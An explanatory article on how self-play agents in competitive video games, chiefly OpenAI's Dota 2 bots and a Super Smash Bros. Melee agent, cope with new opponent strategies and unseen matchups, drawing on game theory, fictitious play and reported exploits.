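# Self-play agents in competitive video games: how they cope with new strategies and new matchups

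## Self-play, matchups and what counts as new to an agent

In self-play, a game-playing program trains against copies of itself, either the current version or versions saved earlier in training. TD-Gammon, which researchers at IBM built in 1992, learned backgammon this way, and AlphaZero later used self-play to reach superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, as DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) recounts. In 2019, two systems using self-play reached professional level at commercial video games. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, and AlphaStar, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, ranking above 99.8% of active human players.

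Unlike in Go, players in Dota 2 and StarCraft II first choose characters or races, and the choice changes what everyone can do. The resulting pairing is called the matchup, and it is a mirror match when both sides choose the same character or race. An agent can therefore face two kinds of novelty. A human may play a familiar matchup in a way that never came up in training, or the matchup itself may be new. Evidence that an agent can handle one kind is mostly not evidence that it can handle the other. For example, an agent that beats professionals at Dota 2 in familiar matchups may not play well in new ones.

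### How a policy learns

In this field, an agent is a program that takes in observations and returns actions. Its policy is the learned rule that connects the two. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) defines OpenAI Five's policy as a function that takes everything the agent has observed so far and gives each possible action a probability. The function is a neural network with about 159 million parameters. Because the policy gives probabilities, the agent can act differently in the same situation, and in some games a policy without that randomness is easy to beat.

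*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which the agent observes the state of the game, acts, receives a reward and moves on to the next state. The aim is to maximize the total reward over time. After each batch of games, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. In self-play, the agent faces opponents of similar skill at every stage, so the opposition improves as the agent does, without extra work.

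The weights stay fixed after training stops. A network with memory can still react to what an opponent did earlier in the same game, but only in ways it learned during training.

### The two games

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Each team defends a base in one corner of a square map and wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy base. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, and weak soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, walk along them in a steady stream. Heroes earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and players spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A team can see only the ground near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decision steps for OpenAI Five. Before play begins, the teams choose their heroes in a draft,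 and the five heroes a team chooses are its lineup. The game had 117 heroes at the time, and OpenAI Five had a hero pool of 17 that it could play.

The StarCraft II matches discussed here are one against one. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own buildings and units, then gathers resources, builds a base and raises an army. The build order, which is the sequence of a player's first buildings and units, commits resources before the player can know what the opponent is planning. To find out, the player has to scout by sending a unit across the map. Some armies beat others almost regardless of skill, so a wrong guess can put a player at a serious disadvantage.

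### Two ways for a game to be new

A single formula can hold both kinds of novelty. Write $W_m(\pi,\sigma)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ beats opponent $\sigma$ in matchup $m$, counting a draw as half a win. Training then tries to raise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim M}\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim O_m}\big[W_m(\pi,\sigma)\big]$$

where $M$ is the distribution of matchups and $O_m$ the distribution of opponents within matchup $m$. In words: draw a matchup, draw an opponent, play, and average the results. (Real training runs chase a rougher target. Berner and colleagues also gave reward for things like collecting gold, because a win or loss after 20,000 steps is a thin signal to learn from.)

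*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar split for two-player games, defining the value of a policy separately for each environment and each set of co-players. Its environments were mazes and racetracks, but pairings of heroes or playable races can be treated as environments in the same way.

Opponent shift means that $O_m$ changes while $M$ stays the same. The Dota heroes or StarCraft races are the same as in training, but the opponent plays them differently. Matchup shift means that $M$ gives positive probability to a matchup that had probability zero in training. The agent has never sampled the function $W_m$ for that matchup against any opponent.

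Engineers choose $M$ when they decide which heroes the training games include. Under self-play, nobody chooses $O_m$ directly, because the opponents are the versions of the agent that training has produced so far. More self-play can therefore widen the range of opponents, at least in principle, but it cannot add a hero that the engineers left out. Human opponents are also an opponent shift almost by definition, since self-play includes none. Berner and colleagues, for example, wanted a policy that beats professional players, and they trained it without any record of human play.

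The questions are separate but not independent, as a small table from Samvelyan and colleagues shows. It gives an agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible result, for three co-players in four environments. The environment with the worst average regret, paired with the co-player with the worst average, gives a regret of 0.4. The highest regret in the table, 0.6, comes from a different environment and co-player, neither of which has a high average. An agent's record against new opponents in one matchup can therefore be a poor guide to its results against the same opponents in another.

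An average can also hide a rare weakness. If one opponent in a thousand beats the agent every time, $J$ barely changes, so game theorists consider the opponent that does best against the agent rather than a typical one.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a win can be scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. The game is symmetric if the players could swap seats without changing anything. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) defines this as the score changing sign when the two agents are swapped. A best response to an opponent is the policy that scores highest against that opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one per side, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

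In such a game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to any opponent. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value $v$ such that the first player has a mixture of strategies that earns at least $v$ on average whatever the second player does, and the second player has a mixture that keeps the first player's average at or below $v$. If the game is symmetric, each player can secure what the other can, so $v=-v$ and $v$ is zero. The first player therefore has a mixture that scores zero or better on average against every opponent.

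"Every possible opponent" includes strategies that nobody has thought of yet, so opponent shift is not a threat to a player who plays the equilibrium mixture. That player does not need to have met the new strategies, recognise them or adapt to them. However, the mixture may not punish bad play. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, which only draws on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

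A policy's exploitability is the average score of the best response to it, minus what equilibrium play would allow, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, since paper beats it every time. Playing rock 50% of the time and the other two 25% each has an exploitability of 0.25. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) uses a closely related measure, the duality gap, which adds up what both players could gain by switching to a best response and is zero only at an equilibrium.

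A new matchup changes the payoffs. If rock's win over scissors counts double and everything else stays the same, the old mixture of a third each is no longer unbeatable. It now loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock, though it broke even against that opponent before. The new equilibrium is rock a quarter of the time, paper half and scissors a quarter, and no one could work that out from the old equilibrium without the new scores. The minimax theorem applies to one table of payoffs at a time, so a policy that solved Protoss against Protoss perfectly would have no guarantee of playing well in Protoss against Zerg.

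Most matchups are not symmetric. When the sides play different races or heroes, the value of the game may not be zero, and equilibrium play guarantees a side only that value, which may be a losing one. The map can also favor one side. Before any heroes were picked, OpenAI Five's win predictor gave Radiant, one of the two teams in Dota 2, a 54% chance of winning if it picked first and 53% if it picked second. Having the contestants play both sides makes the contest as a whole symmetric, but not the individual games.

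All of this concerns exact equilibria, and nobody has computed one for a game of this size. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that computing an equilibrium is generally intractable in complex games. Researchers settle for approximations in which no side can gain more than some small amount by changing its strategy. Balduzzi and colleagues use an equilibrium among a finite population of trained agents, but they acknowledge that paper looks unbeatable in a population that contains only rock and paper.

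The error is hard to measure for the same reason. Calculating true exploitability requires finding the best response to the agent, which in Dota 2 is about as hard as solving the game. People can instead search for an opponent that beats the agent, by training one or by inviting the public to try. A successful search shows that the agent has a weakness, but a failed search doesn't rule one out, because the searchers may not have been good enough.

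### Why self-play forgets, and what averaging does about it

According to Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess, where both players see everything. In games with hidden information, it can oscillate and end in policies that are easy to exploit. Dota 2 and StarCraft II have hidden information because players can't see most of the map.

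Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest game that shows how each new agent can beat its predecessor without the agents getting stronger overall. If the first agent always plays rock, a successor trained to beat it plays paper, the next plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each generation beats its predecessor in every round, so a researcher who tracked only that win rate would see constant improvement. But the third agent loses to the first, and exploitability is 1 in every generation.

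This loss of an ability that an earlier version had is called forgetting, though Berner and colleagues call it strategy collapse. It can happen because the game is non-transitive, meaning that strategies beat one another in a circle. In a transitive game, each agent could be given a rating, and the agent with the higher rating would win. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes a transitive game, where beating the latest version is a sign of progress against all the earlier ones. Most games have both transitive and circular parts. Better aim or quicker reactions help against every opponent, while a choice of army helps against some and hurts against others. A single skill rating can't represent the circular part, because rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating and it wouldn't predict which beats which.

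In 1951, George Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play. Each player chooses the best response to all of the opponent's past choices, not just the latest one, as if the opponent's next choice would be drawn at random from them. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the players' average behaviour approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) works out rock-paper-scissors exactly. Both players begin with rock and break ties in a fixed order. They play rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After $9k^2$ rounds, each player has played rock $3k^2-2k$ times, paper $3k^2$ times and scissors $3k^2+2k$ times. The best response to this average mix of moves gains $2/(9k)$ per round.

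| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

The average of each player's past choices approaches a third each for rock, paper and scissors, but the latest choice can stay the same for long stretches. After 90,000 rounds, both players go on to play rock 601 times in a row, and anyone who faced only that latest choice could beat it with paper every time. To avoid forgetting, an agent therefore has to train against its whole past and then play the average of all its past choices instead of the newest one.

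Averaging can also be slow. In rock-paper-scissors, halving the exploitability takes four times as many rounds. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that averaging is at least that fast in a whole family of larger games built on the same circular pattern, however the players break ties, provided both start alike. Samuel Karlin had conjectured in 1959 that this was true of every zero-sum game. Wang refuted the conjecture with a game of ten actions, and Abernethy and colleagues then showed that the rate can be arbitrarily slow. In their example with 76 actions per player, halving the exploitability takes about 256 times as many rounds. These are hand-built worst cases, and averaging may be faster in Dota 2. But a round in these papers takes only one table lookup, whereas the equivalent for a video game is training a large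 neural network.

Builders of game agents have borrowed fictitious play loosely. In fictitious self-play, the agent trains against an even mixture of its earlier versions, which Samvelyan and colleagues note can waste many games on weak opponents. DeepMind found this insufficient for StarCraft II and moved to a league of agents that included exploiters trained only to find flaws in the others. Berner and colleagues describe their method as similar in spirit to fictitious play, except that the latest policy plays instead of the average. This drops the part of Brown's scheme on which Robinson's proof depends. The loss may matter less than it would in rock-paper-scissors, because a large network changes gradually and can store responses to many old opponents in the same weights. Only games against new opponents can show whether it does matter less.

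### How many matchups there are

StarCraft II has only nine ordered matchups, because the agent and its opponent can each play any of three races. Three of the nine are mirror matches. The order matters because playing Protoss against Zerg is a different task from playing Zerg against Protoss. An agent that can play only one mirror match covers one of the nine matchups.

Dota 2 is another matter. With a pool of 17 heroes, the first team can have any 5 of the 17, and since no two players in a normal game can take the same hero, the second team has any 5 of the remaining 12:

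$$\binom{17}{5}\times\binom{12}{5}=6{,}188\times 792=4{,}900{,}896$$

The same sum for all 117 heroes is

$$\binom{117}{5}\times\binom{112}{5}=167{,}549{,}733\times 134{,}153{,}712\approx 2.2\times10^{16}$$

The pool of 17 thus covers about one matchup in 4.6 billion. An eighteenth hero would add 6,126,120 matchups, more than doubling the pool's total.

An agent that trains on random lineups from its pool does not need to see all 4.9 million of them, because what it learns about a hero in one lineup carries over to others. Under the formula, a hero from outside the pool is a matchup shift, but a lineup from the pool that happened never to come up is not, because it had some probability in training. The number of lineups does mean that nobody can test matchups one by one, and that a claim about "Dota 2" needs to come with a list of heroes.

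### What a new hero changes for the network

When an agent must play with and against a hero it has never met, such as Earthshaker, the most obvious change is in the agent's own actions. Berner and colleagues counted the actions available to OpenAI Five at a typical moment in its two games against the world champions. The average ranged from 8,000 to 80,000 depending on the hero, because heroes have different spells and items and aim them differently. Earthshaker's Fissure creates a line of rock that blocks movement, and using it well requires geometric reasoning. OpenAI Five used the skill badly and rated the hero low, even after training on Earthshaker.

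New heroes also change the threats an agent faces. Against the old heroes it has learned what distance is safe and which enemy to kill first, but a Fissure that cuts off its retreat can make that distance unsafe. The right timing changes too. Heroes become strong at different points in a game, and their strongest abilities take different times to recharge, so an attack that was well timed against one lineup comes too early or too late against another. Similarly, in StarCraft II, a build order that is just fast enough to survive the earliest attack from one race may be too slow against another.

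OpenAI Five also faces a mechanical obstacle that human players don't. Instead of looking at a screen, it receives about 16,000 values at each step, including the names of units, abilities and items. The network has to learn what each name stands for, and if a name never occurs in training, training never adjusts the weights attached to it. A human who reads that a new spell stuns everyone in a line learns something useful before the first game, but an unfamiliar name gives the network no information at best and adds noise at worst. When Berner and colleagues added new inputs to a trained network, they set the new weights to zero so that the network would at first behave exactly as if the inputs were not there, and only further training could give those inputs meaning.

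What the network has learned about position, health, speed, attack damage and the time until an ability is ready might still transfer to a new hero, because these inputs are numbers in the same format for every hero. But OpenAI Five bought items and upgraded abilities by following fixed schedules that people had written for each hero, so a new hero would need its own schedule before the agent could play it sensibly.

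A mild form of matchup shift affected how the OpenAI team measured progress. The team had new agents play against old ones in the current version of the game, which included heroes the old agents had never trained with. This put the old agents at a disadvantage and inflated the new agents' ratings.

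## Two 2017 bots trained on a single mirror match

OpenAI Five grew out of a simpler bot that played Dota 2 one on one, always with the hero Shadow Fiend on both sides. In August 2017, that bot beat several of the best players in the world. Earlier the same year, researchers at MIT and New York University reported an agent that beat professionals at the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, with the character Captain Falcon on both sides. Both agents learned one mirror match by self-play, and both lost to people who tried strategies that had not come up in training. The Melee researchers also studied how their agent performed with other characters, but OpenAI published nothing on how its bot performed with other heroes.

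### Randomising the game to prepare for humans

OpenAI's first learning agent for Dota 2 practised kiting, which means hurting an enemy from a distance while staying out of its reach. *More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) dates the first results to March 1, 2017, when an agent playing the hero Drow Ranger learned to kite an Earthshaker that followed hand-written rules. The agent had more trouble with humans. *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (Peng, 2018) quotes OpenAI researcher Jonathan Raiman, who explained that people moved differently from its training opponents and took paths it did not predict.

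The team responded with domain randomisation, varying properties of the game at random during training. Some heroes walked faster or slower than usual, and sometimes a hero briefly could not walk. OpenAI later wrote that it had also randomised health and starting level, and that the agent then began to beat humans. Similarly, one tester kept beating the one-on-one bot until the team widened the randomisation, and then started to lose.

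None of this put human play into the training games, but it probably helped by keeping the agent from relying on exact habits. If every enemy walks at the same speed, an agent can learn one distance at which it is safe to stop and shoot. But that distance is often wrong when the speed changes from game to game, so the agent does better by watching how quickly the enemy is closing in. That also helps against a human who hesitates or doubles back. Berner and colleagues later gave a similar reason for randomising OpenAI Five's training games, saying that an agent has to meet a wide variety of situations to cope with human strategies.

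The evidence for this is thin, though. OpenAI gave no win rates for either episode. It also didn't report training a second agent for equally long without the extra randomisation, so the agents may have improved partly because they trained for longer.

### How the one-on-one bot worked

In one-on-one Dota 2, both players fight in the middle lane. A player wins by killing the opponent twice or by destroying the first tower guarding the opponent's side of the lane. According to Kotaku, the rules for the bot's main-stage match also restricted some items, such as Bottle and Soul Ring, which help players restore health and mana, the resource heroes spend on spells. OpenAI describes the rules as standard for tournaments, with nothing simplified for the bot.

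Shadow Fiend is a fragile hero that suits aggressive play. Its main spell, Shadowraze (or "raze"), hits a small area at a fixed distance in front of the hero, so a player has to stand in the right place at the right moment. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* notes that bots naturally excel at this kind of precision.

Like OpenAI Five, the bot received data instead of looking at a screen. The data came through the bot interface provided by Valve, the maker of Dota 2, and covered the heroes, the creeps, the terrain near the bot's hero and the courier that carries items. OpenAI intended the data to match what a human can see, but it had gaps. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman recalls that the bot couldn't tell when an opponent was teleporting away because the team hadn't yet added that input. The bot received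 new data ten times a second and had a reaction time of 67 milliseconds, much shorter than a person's, but it acted about as often as an average human player.

The bot earned reward for winning and for simpler things such as health and last hits, which are the killing blows on creeps. OpenAI also trained a version that earned reward only for winning. It learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level. It scored 70 on TrueSkill, a rating computed from game results, while the best bot scored 90, but the win-only version also ran on far fewer machines.

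The full training setup used 60,000 processor cores and 256 graphics processors, and produced about 300 years of play per day. OpenAI (2018) later estimated that training the bot took 8 petaflop/s-days, or about $7\times10^{20}$ operations. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day.

The team trained the bot's creep block separately from the rest of its play. In a creep block, a player walks in front of their own creeps at the start of a game to slow them down. The two sides' creeps then meet closer to that player's tower, and the opponent has to come forward into more dangerous ground. Brockman first trained a network to copy this from recordings of human games. The network sometimes zigzagged down the lane when there were no creeps to block, and a colleague improved it with reinforcement learning. This account is hard to reconcile with *Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI's post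 announcing the bot, which says the bot didn't use imitation learning. But the creep block happens before the opponent appears, so it has little bearing on how the bot handled new strategies.

The item list matters much more. Like OpenAI Five, the bot did not choose its own items. The team wrote a list of a few dozen shopping plans, called item builds, and training games drew from that list at random. Both sides in training were copies of the bot, so it never faced a build that was not on the list, and more training could not change that.

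### The week of The International

The team took the bot to Seattle for The International, the yearly world championship of Dota 2. The bot had improved quickly. In early May, a tester rated 1,500 on MMR, which rates human players online, said that he was getting better faster than the bot was, and about 85% of players have a higher rating than that. On July 8, the bot barely won its first game against a semi-professional tester rated 7,500, a level that only about one player in 10,000 exceeds. It then played these matches against current and former professionals:

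| Date (2017) | Opponent | Opponent's MMR | Games won by bot and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Blitz | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| August 7 | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| August 7 | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| August 9 | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| August 10 | Sumail | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| August 10 | Sumail, against the August 9 version | 8,300 | 1–2 |
| August 11 | Dendi | 7,300 | 2–0 |

Pajkatt won his game with a magic wand, an item that gains charges when nearby enemies cast spells. The player can use these charges to restore health and mana. Pajkatt bought the wand unusually early and saved up more charges than the bot had ever seen, then baited the bot into a fight and healed himself during it. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had learned from games in which nobody had an early wand.

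This was an opponent shift, because no build on the list included an early wand. The team added one that night so that copies of the bot would sometimes buy the wand and sometimes face it. Szymon Sidor, another OpenAI researcher, said in the interview with Y Combinator that the bot had to play such games to learn what the item leads to. The team had no time to start from scratch, so it modified a network that had already been training for some time and had it running again by 11 on Tuesday morning.

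Sumail later noticed that the bot was casting razes from where its opponent could not see it. A spell cast out of the opponent's sight adds no charge to the opponent's wand, a rule the developers had not known about. The bot may have learned this habit from games against the new build, but OpenAI does not say when it appeared.

On Wednesday, the team found a different problem. The bot was taking needless damage from the first wave of creeps, and the semi-professional tester said it was broken. He tried to kill it and lost five times before he worked out how to counter it. The bot was playing badly at first to lure opponents into attacking. This had apparently worked against the other versions in training, but it put the bot at a disadvantage against anyone who waited.

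Arteezy was due in three hours. The team had Monday's version play the first wave and the new version take over after that, and they finished this patch 20 minutes before he arrived. Training continued in the meantime, and the bot learned to counter the bait. Self-play had produced both a poor strategy and the counter to it without the engineers' help, because copies of the bot could play both. Self-play could not have produced a counter to the early wand, because no copy could buy one.

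The results in the table therefore come from several versions of the bot. Arteezy played the patched version and then the retrained one. Sumail lost 6–0 to one version but won two of three games against the version from the day before. Sidor recalled that the previous day's bot was often not good enough to beat the next day's professional. Three games are too few to say how much better Sumail was than the older version. But its loss to him, right after Arteezy's ten defeats, is a reason not to assume that a bot unbeaten against one top player would beat all the others.

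### How the public beat the bot

After the match against Dendi on the main stage, visitors could try to beat the bot. htxt (2017) reports that Valve offered 50 prizes for beating it and that players had claimed them all by the end of the night. At its event there, OpenAI set up machines on which people played more than 1,000 games and tried to win by any means. OpenAI describes three kinds of exploit that worked, but does not say how often each one succeeded.

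One of them was creep pulling. A player walked behind the bot's front tower to where the bot's creeps first appeared and repeatedly lured them away, until dozens were following the player around the map. The tower no longer had enough creeps to protect it and slowly fell, which won the player the game. One of the prize winners told other players that the general strategy was to take the first tower.

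The bot had apparently never seen a game like this in training, although its copies could walk behind a tower just as a human can. The trick takes a long series of steps that bring no last hits and risk a lot of damage, and the tower falls only at the end. Berner and colleagues point out that an agent exploring at random is unlikely to find a skill of this kind. The longer the sequence, and the greater the penalty for deviating from it, the less often the agent will complete it and discover that it works.

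Other players bought Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, which made them much faster than the bot at the start of the game. They could then chase it down for an early kill and use the lead to get the second kill they needed. As with Pajkatt's wand, an unusual purchase changed who would win the first fight. The training list probably had no build with this pair of items, in which case the bot had never faced an opponent that fast so early.

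The remaining exploit took more skill. Several players with an MMR of 6,000 to 7,000 killed the bot at level 1, where heroes start, by landing three to five razes in quick succession. It's less clear what training lacked here. Every copy of the bot had razes, so the gap was probably in how its opponents used them. Perhaps they rarely attacked so hard so early, or perhaps the bot usually dodged well enough that such attacks stopped mattering in training.

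OpenAI wrote that it could fix all three problems in much the same way as the early wand, though it did not report doing so. Any such fix would depend on a human having found the weakness first. For Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, it would mean adding another build to the list. Creep pulling and early razes are patterns of play rather than items, so the engineers would have had to get them into training some other way, for example by writing a scripted opponent that pulls creeps or by rewarding some copies of the bot for trying it.

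Not every odd strategy worked. The Dota 2 personality SirActionSlacks rushed at the bot with couriers but failed to distract it. Brockman and Sidor recalled that one professional later played hundreds of games against the bot and won 20% to 30% of them. According to Sidor, that player used no exploit and won by becoming about as good as the bot at its own style. So a loss to a human didn't always mean the bot had met something new.

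Sidor said the team had expected people to find exploits, since a bot can only learn what its training environment allows. He expected five-on-five to be even harder, because so much of it consists of turning up where the other team doesn't expect you. OpenAI similarly wrote in its post that patching weaknesses one at a time might be enough for a one-on-one bot, but a five-on-five bot would need to handle strange situations it had never seen.

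### No test with another hero

All of these defeats were in the matchup the bot had trained on. Dot Esports describes the games against Dendi, Sumail and Arteezy as Shadow Fiend mirror matches, and the public's exploits depended on items, creeps and Shadow Fiend's own spell. OpenAI published no test of the bot in which either side played another hero.

Commentators nevertheless assumed that it would fail. PC Gamer said the bot could play only the mirror match. Irpan, in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, thought the bot most likely knew only Shadow Fiend against Shadow Fiend. He was applying the rule of thumb that anything a demonstration leaves out should be treated as not yet proven to work. This is a sensible reason not to credit the bot with a wider ability, but it isn't evidence about whether the bot would have failed.

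The assumption is probably right about controlling another hero. A bot that has only cast razes has had no practice with other spells, and it learned when to fight based on how much damage Shadow Fiend can do. It is less clear how the bot would have done if it had played Shadow Fiend against a different hero. It could still have used what it had learned about last hits and the range of its razes, but it might have misjudged the new hero's attacks. It might have lost every game to some heroes and very few to others. OpenAI's earlier kiting agent, which played Drow Ranger against Earthshaker, showed that OpenAI's methods could train an agent on other heroes, but nobody reported moving an agent from one hero to another without more training.

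### The Melee agent

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a 2001 Nintendo GameCube game that still has professional players. Two characters fight on a platform, and each tries to knock the other out of bounds. The more damage a character has taken, the farther a hit sends it flying. The game has 26 characters and many stages, but *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) trained its main agent only on Captain Falcon against Captain Falcon on the Battlefield stage.

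The researchers chose Captain Falcon because he is popular and has no projectile attacks, which their program could not read from the game's memory. His attacks are also slow, so a computer gains less from its quick reactions than it would with most characters. The agent's input was the position, velocity and current action of each character, plus a few other values. It chose among 54 combinations of stick position and button 30 times a second. It received a reward of 1 for each knockout and −1 each time it was knocked out, plus a small reward for dealing more damage than it took.

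The researchers first trained agents against the game's built-in computer opponent. The agents beat it at its hardest setting within a day, but some used a trick. They stood at the edge of the stage and took the first hit of a two-hit attack. The second hit then missed and carried the computer opponent over the edge. Firoiu and colleagues judged that none of these agents would challenge even a low-level competitive player, since the computer opponent plays nothing like an experienced human.

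Self-play worked much better. After two weeks of training against old versions of itself, the agent played ten professionals ranked between 16th and 70th, at two tournaments. It outscored each of them in knockouts, with a total of 65 to 36. It beat the highest-ranked, S2J, whom some consider the best Captain Falcon player in the world, by 4 to 2.

Part of that success came from speed. The agent reacted in 33 milliseconds, while humans need more than 200. When the researchers added a delay, agents stayed fairly strong at 2 or 4 frames (the game runs at 60 per second) but got much worse at around 6 to 10. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) trained agents with a delay of about 200 milliseconds or more and had them play Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom. An ordinary agent lost all six games. An agent with an added network that predicted the game's present state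 from delayed information won three and lost five, and a version with a slightly longer delay won two and lost five. The 2017 agent could make up for poor choices with reactions that no human has, so its results don't show that it understood strategy better than the professionals.

Those reactions didn't help against an opponent who did almost nothing. One player found that if he crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent didn't attack and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suggested that training had lacked diversity. The agent had only played old copies of itself, which had no reason to crouch there. This opponent shift shows that even a weak strategy can be new to an agent. Crouching at the edge would presumably lose to most competent humans, which may be why self-play never prepared the agent for it.

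### Changing the character in Melee

Unlike OpenAI, the Melee researchers reported what happened when the matchup changed. As they had expected, the agent performed "much worse" with a different character or stage. However, they gave no scores and didn't distinguish between changing the agent's character and changing its opponent's.

They also tried to train one network to play several characters, without much success. The network tended to use only the few moves that were good for all of them, and did not adjust its strategy to each character. So they trained a separate network for each of six popular characters, and had the six play against one another for several days. These networks challenged Firoiu, a mid-level player, and did not show the earlier agent's odd behaviour.

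The researchers suspected that the variety of opponents had made the networks harder to exploit. They trained further networks against the six, and none found a simple trick that beat them, so the researchers tentatively called the weakness resolved. If they were right, practice across more matchups also helped against new strategies. But each network now faced five other networks as well as new characters, and the benefit could have come from either. Also, a human had found the crouching trick, and further networks trained by similar methods may overlook the same tricks as the six.

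The most precise evidence about changing characters comes from an experiment on training time. The researchers retrained a network from one character to another and measured how many hours it needed to break even, on average, against the set of six. They compared this with the time an untrained network needed.

| New character | Hours from scratch | Fastest transfer | Slowest transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
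| Sheik | 36 | 3, from Peach | 9, from Captain Falcon |
| Marth | 40 | 5, from Sheik | 11, from Fox |
| Fox | 31 | 2, from Falco | 8, from Sheik |
| Falco | 35 | 2, from Fox | 9, from Sheik |
| Peach | 26 | 2, from Sheik | 6, from Captain Falcon |
| Captain Falcon | 53 | 9, from Sheik | 13, from Fox |

Retraining a network for another character took about 7 hours on average, compared with about 37 hours for training from scratch. Much of what a network had learned was evidently useful for other characters. Firoiu and colleagues give the examples of staying on the stage, attacking towards the opponent and dodging or shielding. Retraining worked best between similar characters, and switching between Fox and Falco, which players regard as near copies, took only two hours in either direction.

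But no network could break even with a new character straight away. Even Fox and Falco needed those two hours, and a Captain Falcon network needed 5 to 10 hours to learn any of the other five. The experiment therefore supports the claim that changing characters hurts performance, at least when the agent itself has to play the new character. It doesn't show how badly the networks played before retraining, or what would happen if only the opponent switched. Melee is also a different game, played by a different network, so the experiment can't replace the missing test of OpenAI's Dota 2 bot.

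Later Melee agents got their variety from human games. *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)* (vladfi1) describes a successor to the 2017 agent that starts by imitating recorded human matches and plays much more like a person as a result. In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to play all 26 characters, first on about 840,000 recordings of human games and then with reinforcement learning only in Fox mirror matches. The network won 240 of 244 mirror matches against 14 other agents, using characters those agents could play.

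Before the reinforcement learning, a version of Faynt had won 69.7% of 152 games on an earlier form of the test. Practice in a single mirror match may therefore have improved the network's play with other characters, after it had learned the basics of each from human games. The two tests differed, so they don't measure that gain exactly. The opposing agents also played with a delay of 21 or 24 frames, while Faynt had no added delay, and Janati and colleagues did not work out how much that contributed to its wins.

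## OpenAI Five and its pool of 17 heroes

OpenAI's one-on-one bot played a single hero, and the Melee researchers ended up with a separate network for each character. OpenAI Five, built for the full five-on-five game, used one network to play any lineup from a pool of 17 heroes. It began with a single matchup, in which both teams had the same five heroes: Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich. OpenAI (2018) reports that in this matchup, the version of June 6, 2018 beat a team of Valve employees and won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team. In July, OpenAI dropped the mirror match and announced a pool of 18 heroes. It later removed Lich because a new version of Dota 2 had changed his abilities, which left 17.

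### One network for every hero

The agent, which OpenAI called a team of five neural networks, consists of five copies of one network with identical weights. According to Berner and colleagues, each copy controls one hero, keeps its own memory of the game and receives an extra input that identifies its hero. The other inputs are nearly the same for all five because a team in Dota 2 shares its view of the map. About 84% of the weights are in one large recurrent layer, which carries memory from one step to the next.

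Because the copies share weights, practice with one hero changes how the network plays all of them. This can help, since a lesson about when to retreat with Sniper may also hold for Viper, but it can also hurt, as the Melee researchers found when they tried a shared network. Berner and colleagues report no such problem, but they did not report a comparison with separate networks, so it's hard to say why sharing worked better in Dota 2. OpenAI Five's very large network and much longer training may have helped. Another possible reason is that each Dota hero has its own list of spells, while every Melee character uses the same stick and buttons.

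### Random lineups, items and lanes

Each training game began with two random lineups from the pool. By April 2019, according to OpenAI (2019), the agent had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, or roughly 500 million games of 45 minutes. If the system drew the two lineups independently, a pool of 17 heroes allows about 38 million pairs of lineups, and the agent would have played each pair about 14 times on average. This figure is rough because the pool changed during training, but human opponents were very unlikely to find a lineup within the pool that the agent had not seen.

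The system also varied the conditions within each matchup by slightly changing what heroes started with, such as their gold, experience, armour and speed. Berner and colleagues also randomised the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that gives a valuable reward to the team that kills it. Early in training, the agents always lost to Roshan and could have learned to avoid him permanently. Because his health was sometimes close to zero, they could kill him by accident and learn that it was worth doing.

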